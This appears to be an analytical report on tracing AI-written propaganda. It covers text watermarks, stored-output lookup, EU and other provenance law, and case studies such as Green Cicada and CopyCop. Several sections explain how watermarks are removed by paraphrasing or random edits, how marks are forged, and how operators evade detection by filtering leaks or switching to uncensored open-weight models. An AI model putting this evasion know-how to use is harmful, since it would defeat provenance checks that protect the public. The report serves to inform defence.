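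In the same example, the evidence comes from cases where the two candidates are different words. The winner then has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, because only one of the two has to have a 1. When the candidates are the same word, the winner has a 1 only half the time. If both words are equally likely, the average score is 62.5% instead of 50%. If the model is 99% sure of "grey", the average is 50.5%, and the mark almost disappears. More advanced models may therefore carry weaker marks. Dathathri and colleagues point out that these models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human preferences can reduce variety further.

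Google tested the watermark on live traffic, comparing nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by at most 0.02%. In a separate test on a smaller model, watermarking with a 30-round tournament slowed text generation by 0.57%. Google then put the watermark into Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues also found that it works about equally well in different languages, which is useful for tracking operations aimed at several countries.

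Anthropic has adopted a version of the same method. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 has the mark and that users can't turn it off. Anthropic is adding it to older models too.

Claude's mark covers only words that Claude chose. If a person writes a post and asks Claude to correct the punctuation, the few changed words will probably contain too little evidence to detect. This is an advantage over text detectors, which often flag human writing after light editing. A translation by Claude carries the full mark, so an operator who writes comments in Russian and an exile who needs help with English would both publish marked text if Claude translated for them.

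The watermark contains no information about the user, so it can't show that two accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic's key also can't detect text from another company's model. After a positive result, investigators know which provider to contact, but they would need that provider's records to have a chance of identifying the operator.

### OpenAI's delayed watermark

The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* (2024) reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. OpenAI watermarked other media first, adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

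On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would watermark text to comply with European law. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the system is called textGrain. It covers eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on.

This arrangement excludes much of the text an investigator would want to test. Automated accounts usually reach a model through the API, where an operator has no reason to request a watermark. Many of the operators OpenAI has exposed worked outside the EU. OpenAI's watermark will therefore probably appear far more often in the text of ordinary European users than in propaganda.

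OpenAI's watermark detector also has modest performance on short texts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages with a target false positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words lowered the detection rate to 17%.

These figures allow a rough estimate for social media, assuming that the evidence builds up evenly along a text and the scores follow normal curves. The detector would catch only about 18% of unedited 40-token posts. If an investigator pooled 20 such posts, the detector would recognise them almost every time. Even if the operator had edited the posts as heavily as in OpenAI's test, it would recognise the pool about 66% of the time. The false positive rate in each case would be 1%, which is too high for testing every account on a platform but low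 enough for a short list of suspects.

OpenAI's results are much weaker than those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who caught 98.4% of 200-token texts with a far lower false positive rate. Their 2023 test used a small model and a watermark strong enough to change the model's word choice noticeably. A company with paying customers has to protect the quality of its text when adding a watermark, and its newer models may offer fewer chances to insert one.

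### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without clearly damaging the text. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying or light editing.

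One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text still answers the prompt as well as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The proof relies on the low false positive rate that any useful watermark needs. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt can carry the mark. An attacker who keeps making random changes and rejects those that lower the quality will almost certainly end up with a good answer that is unmarked. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to every scheme, including those with a secret key.

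The new text can differ in meaning from the old one, as long as it is as good a response to the prompt. This suits propaganda, where many different posts could serve the operator equally well. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed three kinds of text watermark with little loss of quality.

The attack assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of a text, which might be hard for a weak attacker. Zhang and colleagues reply that the marked model can grade its own answers, and that checking a text is usually easier than writing it. They expect judging quality to become easier as models improve. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't replace it with another good one, but the model also has no freedom to add a mark.

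The proof shows that someone can remove a watermark, but it doesn't show that operators will try. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can make misinformation more expensive to produce, though they won't stop a determined attacker. Operators who publish refusals without reading them are hardly determined attackers.

An operator also has to remove the watermark from nearly every post. If a network published 1,000 posts of 40 tokens each, and only a fifth of them still carried the watermark, with 60% of their tokens green, the pooled z-score for all 1,000 posts would be 8. The investigator would need the right list of accounts to get this result, but occasional carelessness could then expose a network even if every post looked clean on its own.

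Less thorough rewording weakens watermarks but does not always erase them. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) found that heavy rewording reduced detection of watermarked 300-token texts from 100% to 57%, at a 1% false positive rate.

### Forged marks

People can also fake watermarks. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of threats to language models, describes spoofing attacks, in which people make human writing appear to come from a watermarked model. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the unsolved problems of watermarks like theirs.

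Someone could use a forged watermark to discredit a dissident's genuine statement, or to make a campaign appear to come from a different company's model. The forger may not need to break the watermark, because having Claude translate a person's statement puts a real mark on that person's words. A mark is therefore evidence that a text passed through a model, but much weaker evidence that the account publishing it is a bot.

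Keeping a watermark's detection method secret helps prevent forgery but makes results harder to check. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a provider can publish the method, or keep it private and answer queries. In their scheme, anyone who can work out the green lists could also forge the watermark by writing text that fits them. If the provider keeps the key to itself, outsiders have to trust its answers.

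The provider can protect itself against forgeries by keeping copies of its models' outputs. In the hisvault.eth hoax, OpenAI could establish that its models had not generated the supposed error message. A watermark alone can't expose a forgery that passes the detector.

### Looking up stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues propose relying mainly on stored outputs for detection. The provider stores every text its model produces. When someone submits a suspicious text, software finds the most similar text in the collection. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service reports that the model probably wrote the submitted text. Rewording doesn't necessarily prevent a match, because a reworded text usually keeps much of the original's meaning and many of its words.

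The researchers tested the lookup on two collections of 15 million machine-written passages, one based on books and one on Wikipedia. At a false positive rate of 1%, it recognised 97.3% of reworded book passages and 80.4% of reworded Wikipedia passages, down from 90.0% for Wikipedia when only one million passages were stored. A larger collection contains more passages that happen to resemble a given human-written text, so the threshold for a match has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. A popular chatbot would soon produce far more than 15 million texts.

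Lookup also works less well on short texts. It recognised fewer than a quarter of reworded texts when it had only about 20 tokens to compare, but did much better from about 50. Many social media posts fall between those lengths. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of rewording reduced lookup's accuracy by 75%, although it's unclear how much of the original meaning remained.

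Exact copies are much easier to find, and OpenAI used them to link ChatGPT users to posts in the Rybar case. A watermark detector would find little evidence in any one of those short posts.

| | Watermark | Stored outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check a text | Anyone with the key or access to a detector | The provider, or people who use its lookup service |
| One short post | Little evidence | Strong evidence for an exact copy, weak for a reworded one |
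| Link to the operator | None | Account, time and prompt, if the provider keeps them with the text |
| Cost | Slightly slower writing | Storage for every output and a search for every query |
| Privacy | No need to keep conversations | The provider keeps everyone's outputs |

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take up five terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. One search of a collection that large took 130 seconds on a laptop. ChatGPT has far more users now, but storage is still unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large AI company.

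Privacy is a harder problem, because even a service that only answers yes or no reveals something about other people's conversations. An employer could submit an anonymous complaint to learn whether its author had used ChatGPT, and a government could do the same with a dissident's pamphlet. Providers can limit this by restricting who may use the service, but they would still have to keep text that users might want deleted.

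False positives also rule out looking up every post. At a 1% false positive rate, a platform that checked 100 million human-written posts a day would get a million false matches. Lookup is more useful once other evidence has pointed to a group of accounts. An exact match could then connect some of them to one customer, which no watermark now in use can do.

### What the law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Providers don't have to mark text that was in circulation before August, as the law firm Cobalt explains. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of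 worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. A company that serves the European market without signing must still obey the law and prove in another way that its marking is adequate.

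Under the code, providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but don't have to mark anything shorter, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The first draft, in *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), had listed very short texts as a difficult case because marking them would reduce their quality.

Two hundred tokens are about 150 words, so the exception covers almost every reply a fake citizen would post. A bot that requests one reply at a time could stay below the limit, but an operator who asks for 50 tweets in a single request would get an output well above it, and each tweet could contain a small part of the mark. The rules should help more against fake news sites, because their articles are usually long enough to require a watermark and to give a detector enough evidence.

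Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks. According to Freshfields, researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and law enforcement get free access without volume limits. The law firm PLMJ says the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is less reliable, so ordinary users will have fewer chances to test a suspicious post. OpenAI is likewise giving researchers access first.

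Each provider has its own key, so an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to try several detectors. Each extra detector adds false positives, as with ordinary text detectors. The code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. This will save investigators work, but they will still need stricter thresholds if they run many tests.

According to Mondaq, an earlier draft of the code suggested logging for text where other marks were unreliable. In the final version, providers can keep such logs as an extra measure, but the code doesn't require them or a service like the one Krishna and colleagues proposed.

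Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes a machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator running a covert campaign is unlikely to label its articles. The rule could still give authorities a reason to act against a publisher within their reach, even if the articles contain nothing false.

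China also requires visible labels. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes a 2025 national standard that covers text, images, audio, video and virtual environments, and sets out where each label must appear and what it must contain. People can leave out a visible label when they copy a text, but a program that publishes whatever it receives might publish the label too, much as earlier bots published refusals.

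California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers to offer a detection tool and mark their output, but only for images, video and audio, not text. A provider that serves only American customers therefore has no duty under that law to watermark the posts its model writes.

### Models that anyone can run

Most text watermarks change how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, not the model itself. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls that program, so the developer can supply a watermark but can't make anyone use it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes watermarks hard to enforce. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a cat-and-mouse contest between the large providers and open-source developers that began as soon as the European rules took effect.

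Stored outputs don't help with open-weight models either, because the developer never receives the outputs. If watermarks and lookups make hosted models riskier for operators, more operators will have a reason to switch to open-weight ones.

Researchers have therefore tried to put marks into the model's parameters. Dathathri and colleagues describe one approach, in which developers train a model to respond in a recognisable way to secret trigger phrases. This can help a developer show that someone is using its model without permission. The model's ordinary output contains no mark, so the method can't identify a post that a bot wrote in response to its operator's prompt. An investigator who knew the trigger could test a suspected bot by sending it the phrase, but only if the bot answers strangers.

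For images, developers have trained the mark into the model itself, so that it appears in everything the model produces. Zhang and colleagues cite several such schemes. An equivalent for text would not depend on the user's software, but it would have to survive further training by anyone who downloads the model. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility argument would also apply to it, because the proof doesn't depend on how the mark got into the text.

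A mark can also pass from one model to another. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes the traces that watermarked text leaves in models trained on it. Its test counts green tokens, as in the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and calculates how likely the count would be without a watermark. If an operator trained an open-weight model on text from a watermarked chatbot, the model's output might contain a faint version of the chatbot's mark. This trace could help investigators work out how the model was made, but it would not identify the operator.

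## How quickly operators remove each trace

Operators can learn to remove the traces that expose them. In 2023, Yang and Menczer predicted that people running botnets like fox8 would filter out posts with telltale phrases and move to models without safeguards. To check such predictions, investigators need operations they have seen more than once, or changes they can date.

Some operators changed models quickly. The network that Linvill and Warren studied switched from ChatGPT to Dolphin between May and June 2024, and by October 2024 the Russian operation CopyCop was reportedly running a model on its own servers. But many others were still using commercial chatbots in 2026.

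Filtering is harder to confirm, because a filter that works leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Most of the fox8 leaks were refusals, and the search that found the botnet relied on one stock phrase. The leaks investigators have quoted from operations in 2025 and 2026 are mostly requests for missing information or comments on a finished text, which a filter for refusal phrases would let through. Such filters could explain this pattern, but there are other explanations. Newer models word their refusals less uniformly, some providers label refusals so that customers' software can detect them, and models without safeguards seldom refuse.

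### Green Cicada

On 13 August 2024, the Australian cybersecurity company CyberCX published *Green Cicada Network*, which describes at least 5,000 accounts on X that a language-model system almost certainly controlled. Most were dormant, but activity had risen sharply in July. The system reworded other people's posts on divisive subjects, mostly American politics, and published the results as posts and replies. It probably used a Chinese-language model, and CyberCX found links to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu. CyberCX thought a single developer with high-end consumer hardware could have been behind the network.

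A malfunction exposed the network. According to CyberCX (2024), its researchers noticed in May that a cluster of accounts had started posting the same AI-generated response. Some accounts also posted a message that began "As an AI language model" and then said the author had to follow the Chinese government's guidelines. The Australian news site Crikey describes this message as a leaked instruction (article reposted on a discussion forum by Deceptichum), but it reads more like the start of a refusal.

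D'Souza (2024), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reported that outsiders could also provoke the accounts with phrases such as "I leave it to your discretion", which drew a stock reply in which the account identified itself as an AI. The accounts' profile pictures came from Russian websites and were easy to trace.

The operators were already correcting their mistakes before CyberCX published anything about the network, so its report can't have prompted the corrections. TechNadu's *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign* reports a fall in malformed outputs and says that X had acted against the accounts only sporadically. CyberCX predicted that a more mature version of the system would be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect.

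*A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the network had returned, with accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and posting AI-generated comments about each country's politics and culture. In November 2025, accounts in all three groups spread corruption allegations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
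| Accounts found | At least 5,000 | 130 |
| Identities | Profile pictures copied from Russian websites | Accounts stolen from real people, at least in the Australian group |
| Leaked text | The same response from a whole cluster, and statements that the author was an AI | Occasional requests for missing input |
| Other evidence | Links to a researcher in China | Location data, a Chinese broadcaster's watermark, and a resemblance to the 2024 network |

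The new accounts looked much more convincing. Crikey reports that the 27 Australian accounts had an average of 650 followers, and that several had posted unrelated material before June 2025, when the operators probably took them over. The accounts mixed posts about community events with flattering comparisons between China and Australia.

Their leaks were also harder to spot. One account published a message that began "Please provide me with the news event", apparently because the software had sent the model an instruction but not the news to discuss. A search for refusal phrases would not have found this. Another account, supposedly American, recommended a local farmers' market with a picture that had the watermark of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

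The researchers relied mainly on patterns across accounts. The posts resembled those of the 2024 network in phrasing, word counts and hashtags, and the accounts had a similar network structure. X's location feature showed that some accounts had connected through X's Android app for China, and information on eight accounts pointed directly to a Chinese origin.

Eighteen months after CyberCX's report, the operators had replaced the accounts and no longer published the same error across a whole cluster, but they were still leaking prompts. CyberCX's prediction has proved only partly right, since outsiders still found 130 accounts, although X's location data helped. *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that X suspended the network after Crikey asked about it. ASPI saw the similarities as a sign of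 continuity in tactics. They don't prove that the same people were in charge, because another team with the same software could produce similar posts.

### CopyCop

CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, is a network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs them with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The sites use a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets and publish them alongside a smaller number of invented stories meant to damage particular politicians.

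Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (9 May 2024) covers a group of sites that had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same prompt, an instruction to take a conservative stance against President Macron's liberal policies. All of them drew on two French news outlets, so a single fault in the software that handled those outlets could explain them all. Other articles contained the phrase "an AI language model" or a note that the model had used a conservative tone "as requested by the user". One leak listed who should look good (Republicans, Donald Trump and Russia, among others) and who should look bad.

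The operators responded within days. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found 120 new domain names, nearly all registered between 10 and 12 May. The new sites did not use the traffic-measuring tool that had helped Recorded Future link the old ones, so the operators lost their own detailed visitor statistics. Most of the sites also ran on American rather than Russian servers. By late June, Recorded Future saw fewer traces of AI in the articles, although it gave no count for either period.

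Other traces remained. The May report had explained that image file names revealed which articles CopyCop had copied, but the new sites still used such names. More than 250 headlines on 58 sites contained "Special Report" followed by a two-digit number, probably a leftover from the model's output. Most sites had exactly ten invented journalists, whose biographies repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". Recorded Future found the new sites through their registration patterns and the image file names they had in common, neither of which depends on the wording of the articles.

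After the traces were published, the operators removed the tracking tool and most of the Russian hosting and reduced the leaks, but they didn't change the image names. They may have made only the easiest changes, or missed the part of the report about image names.

In October 2024, the Washington Post reported that CopyCop was using its own servers to run an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, modified to refuse fewer requests. The GRU had reportedly helped pay for the servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives supporting evidence, including a login page for a self-hosted chatbot on a domain linked to Dougan and code visible in an interview he gave to French television.

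Recorded Future is less certain about the exact model. A leaked message gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff that Meta gives for its own model. Recorded Future then named the two most popular uncensored versions of Meta's model as likely candidates. One belongs to the Dolphin family, which the Clemson network had also adopted.

After the change, OpenAI could no longer see CopyCop's requests, but leaked model text continued to appear in the articles. On 19 February 2025, one site published a model-generated message stating that the model could not open websites and mentioning a request for data in JSON format. In June, a story about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a note praising the story's "objective and factual" tone. Recorded Future argues that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which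 makes such slips harder for operators to avoid. CopyCop's articles fit this explanation, but they had also often contained leaked text while the network apparently used OpenAI's models, and nobody has published a leak rate for either period.

CopyCop kept expanding despite the leaks. It set up at least 300 websites in roughly the first eight months of 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

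### Em dashes and AI images

By 2025, many internet users saw the em dash as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI reported in October that a scam network, probably in Cambodia, had asked ChatGPT to leave the dashes out or had removed them by hand. Scammers have a reason to do this, because suspicious victims are less likely to pay.

The same report describes an influence operation from China that, unlike the scammers, left the em dashes in. Both groups used ChatGPT while people were openly discussing em dashes. OpenAI named the operation "Nine—emdash Line", after the nine-dash line China uses to claim most of the South China Sea. Its operators generated posts that accused Vietnam of damaging the sea's environment, criticised Marcos, and attacked Hong Kong's democracy activists.

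OpenAI identified the scam network even though its operators had removed the em dashes. A user who asks the model to avoid em dashes also leaves that request in the provider's records, although many honest people ask for the same thing.

OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) also shows that an operation may depend little on one model. OpenAI banned the operation's ChatGPT accounts, but part of its network on X stayed active, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered those accounts independently. OpenAI does not say where their later posts came from. The operators might have used another model, published texts they had already generated, or written posts themselves. The accounts were still easy to recognise because they recycled videos and hashtags from earlier operations and used stock photographs or default usernames.

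Another operation, the Russian "Stop News", changed more after its exposure. It made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images when OpenAI described it in October 2024. By June 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had found that the operation's use of such images "has fallen drastically" since the reports by OpenAI and Meta. The decline therefore took at most about eight months.

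The people behind Stop News returned to ChatGPT after their ban. OpenAI found that they now asked mainly for text, including scripts and prompts for videos that they apparently made with other companies' tools. They still posed as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain, so investigators could recognise them without the images.

### Fewer posts and slower accounts

Each of these cases covers a few operations. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares thousands of accounts on X over three years. The company is a US government contractor that sells analysis of foreign influence, so it benefits if customers believe the threat is becoming more sophisticated. It has published a summary and offers the full report on request.

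Two Six trained machine-learning models to find accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, did not disclose a link to either government, and were automated or misrepresented who ran them. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country in each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, the number of posts they published fell by half. The accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. The typical pro-Russian account used six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024.

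Accounts that post less often take longer to expose through shared targets, but it is unclear whether operators slowed down deliberately. Two Six did not necessarily follow the same accounts from year to year, and X may have suspended the busiest ones. Two Six also excluded burner accounts, which exist to share a single story, and deep-cover accounts, which discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. If operators moved their posting to such accounts, the sample would show a decline even if total posting had not changed. The bot farm on X included accounts that complained about American electricity prices and had two or three posts each. Two Six might have excluded these as either burner or deep-cover accounts.

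Errors by the detection models probably don't explain the decline. Their average precision was 86%, so about 14% of the accounts they flagged did not belong in the sample. Even if none of those accounts had posted anything, they would have lowered the sample's average by only about 14%. The models' average recall of 83% can only cover accounts the researchers already knew how to classify, so it doesn't show whether the models missed a kind of account that nobody has identified.

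### Why operators keep leaving traces

Graphika's November 2025 review of AI-enabled operations found that operators still published leftover prompts and profile pictures with visible watermarks, which is evidence against rapid adaptation. One Chinese network, Falsos Amigos, republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN on 11 websites while hiding their origin, but some of its images still displayed CGTN's logo. One site's source code also contained a prompt, apparently given to OpenAI's image generator, that asked for a "vibrant and sleek logo design".

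Operators also kept using AI models from companies that could monitor them. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese group that was still writing its posts with ChatGPT in 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes suspected state propaganda institutions among the users it describes. Trend Micro describes a man who switched to fully AI-written posts after September 2025. Open-weight models were widely available by then, but his software prompted Google's Gemini to play a patriotic American veteran.

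The Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi shows that one organisation can use both hosted and open-weight models. But CyberScoop points out that OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account in an operation with hundreds of staff, so the case may reflect one employee's preference rather than the organisation's decision.

Operators may stay with hosted models partly because of their quality. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no very good models existed for spreading Russian news. The Llama versions that CopyCop probably used are small, and their leaks suggest that they often misinterpreted instructions. But operators don't seem to need the best models. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

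Habit probably matters as well. OpenAI has repeatedly found operators adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. An operator who uses a chatbot for translations, office reports and posts would have to change several routines at once to stop using it.

Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for organisations with government support. Open-weight models are free, and Green Cicada may have run on consumer hardware. An operator still needs someone who can set up and maintain the system, which is a bigger obstacle for a person working alone.

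Operators have less reason to check their posts for traces when the penalties for exposure are weak. Suppose exposure costs an operator $500 in replacement accounts, and checking every post would cut the monthly risk of exposure from 20% to 5%. Checking would then save an average of $75 a month, enough to pay for only a few hours of work. The actual cost of exposure is unknown, but Stop News returned after its ban, and part of Nine—emdash Line never stopped. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* called X's bot farm announcement the platform's first public takedown in years.

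Operators may also have little audience to lose. In Two Six's data, the typical account received one reaction for every three to 50 posts.

### The operations nobody has caught

Nearly all this evidence comes from operations that were caught, so the most careful operators are missing from it. This can make operators as a group look less adaptable than they are.

Suppose that 100 operations leak prompts or refusals. Each year, half of them learn to stop, and 50 new operations that leak begin. The number of operations without leaks would grow by 50 a year, but investigators would still find 100 leaking operations every year and might conclude that nobody was learning.

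The same problem affects operations that return. Murray and colleagues could connect the 2026 accounts to Green Cicada because their phrasing, word counts and hashtags were still similar. If the operators had changed all of these, the researchers might have reported a new network or found nothing. Investigators can recognise a returning operation only if it has kept at least one trace, so the known cases cannot include one that removed them all.

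Operations found through evidence other than published refusals would make a more useful sample. OpenAI could count how many of the operations it discovered through its own records had ever published a refusal. That sample would include some careful operators, such as those behind the Burke Institute, who told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. It would still exclude anyone who used only open-weight models.

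Comparing two lists of operations can also give a rough minimum for the total. If a search for leaks found 20 operations, a provider's records revealed 30, and six appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 30 / 6, or 100. This calculation assumes that the two methods find operations independently, but careful operators are likely to be missing from both lists, and companies that share tips find more of the same cases. Both effects make the estimate too low.

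### Comparing the traces

The table below gives the time from the first known exposure to the first evidence that a trace had disappeared or become rarer, so an operator may have made the change earlier. The fastest complete change was a switch to another provider's model, which stopped the first provider from seeing new requests. Investigators have documented only partial removal of leaks and coordination signals. No published case shows an operator removing a text watermark, but such watermarks became common only in 2026.

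| Trace | Effort to remove | Shortest observed time to removal | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked refusal | Low | Complete removal unknown; fewer in under two months (Clemson network) | Other leaked text, style and coordination signals |
| Prompt leak | Low for one recurring fault, higher for every stray message | Complete removal unknown; fewer in about six weeks (CopyCop) | Image names, invented authors and registration patterns |
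| Style | Low for one sign, such as the em dash; unknown for all of a model's habits | Unknown | Vocabulary and sentence structure, and any request to change the style in a provider's records |
| Coordination | High | Complete removal unknown; new websites within three days (CopyCop) | Reused images, shared targets and similar wording |
| Provider records | Moderate, since the operator has to run a model | Under two months for new requests (Clemson network) | Any older records the provider kept, and all public traces |
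| Watermark | Unknown for real operations | Unknown | Unknown |
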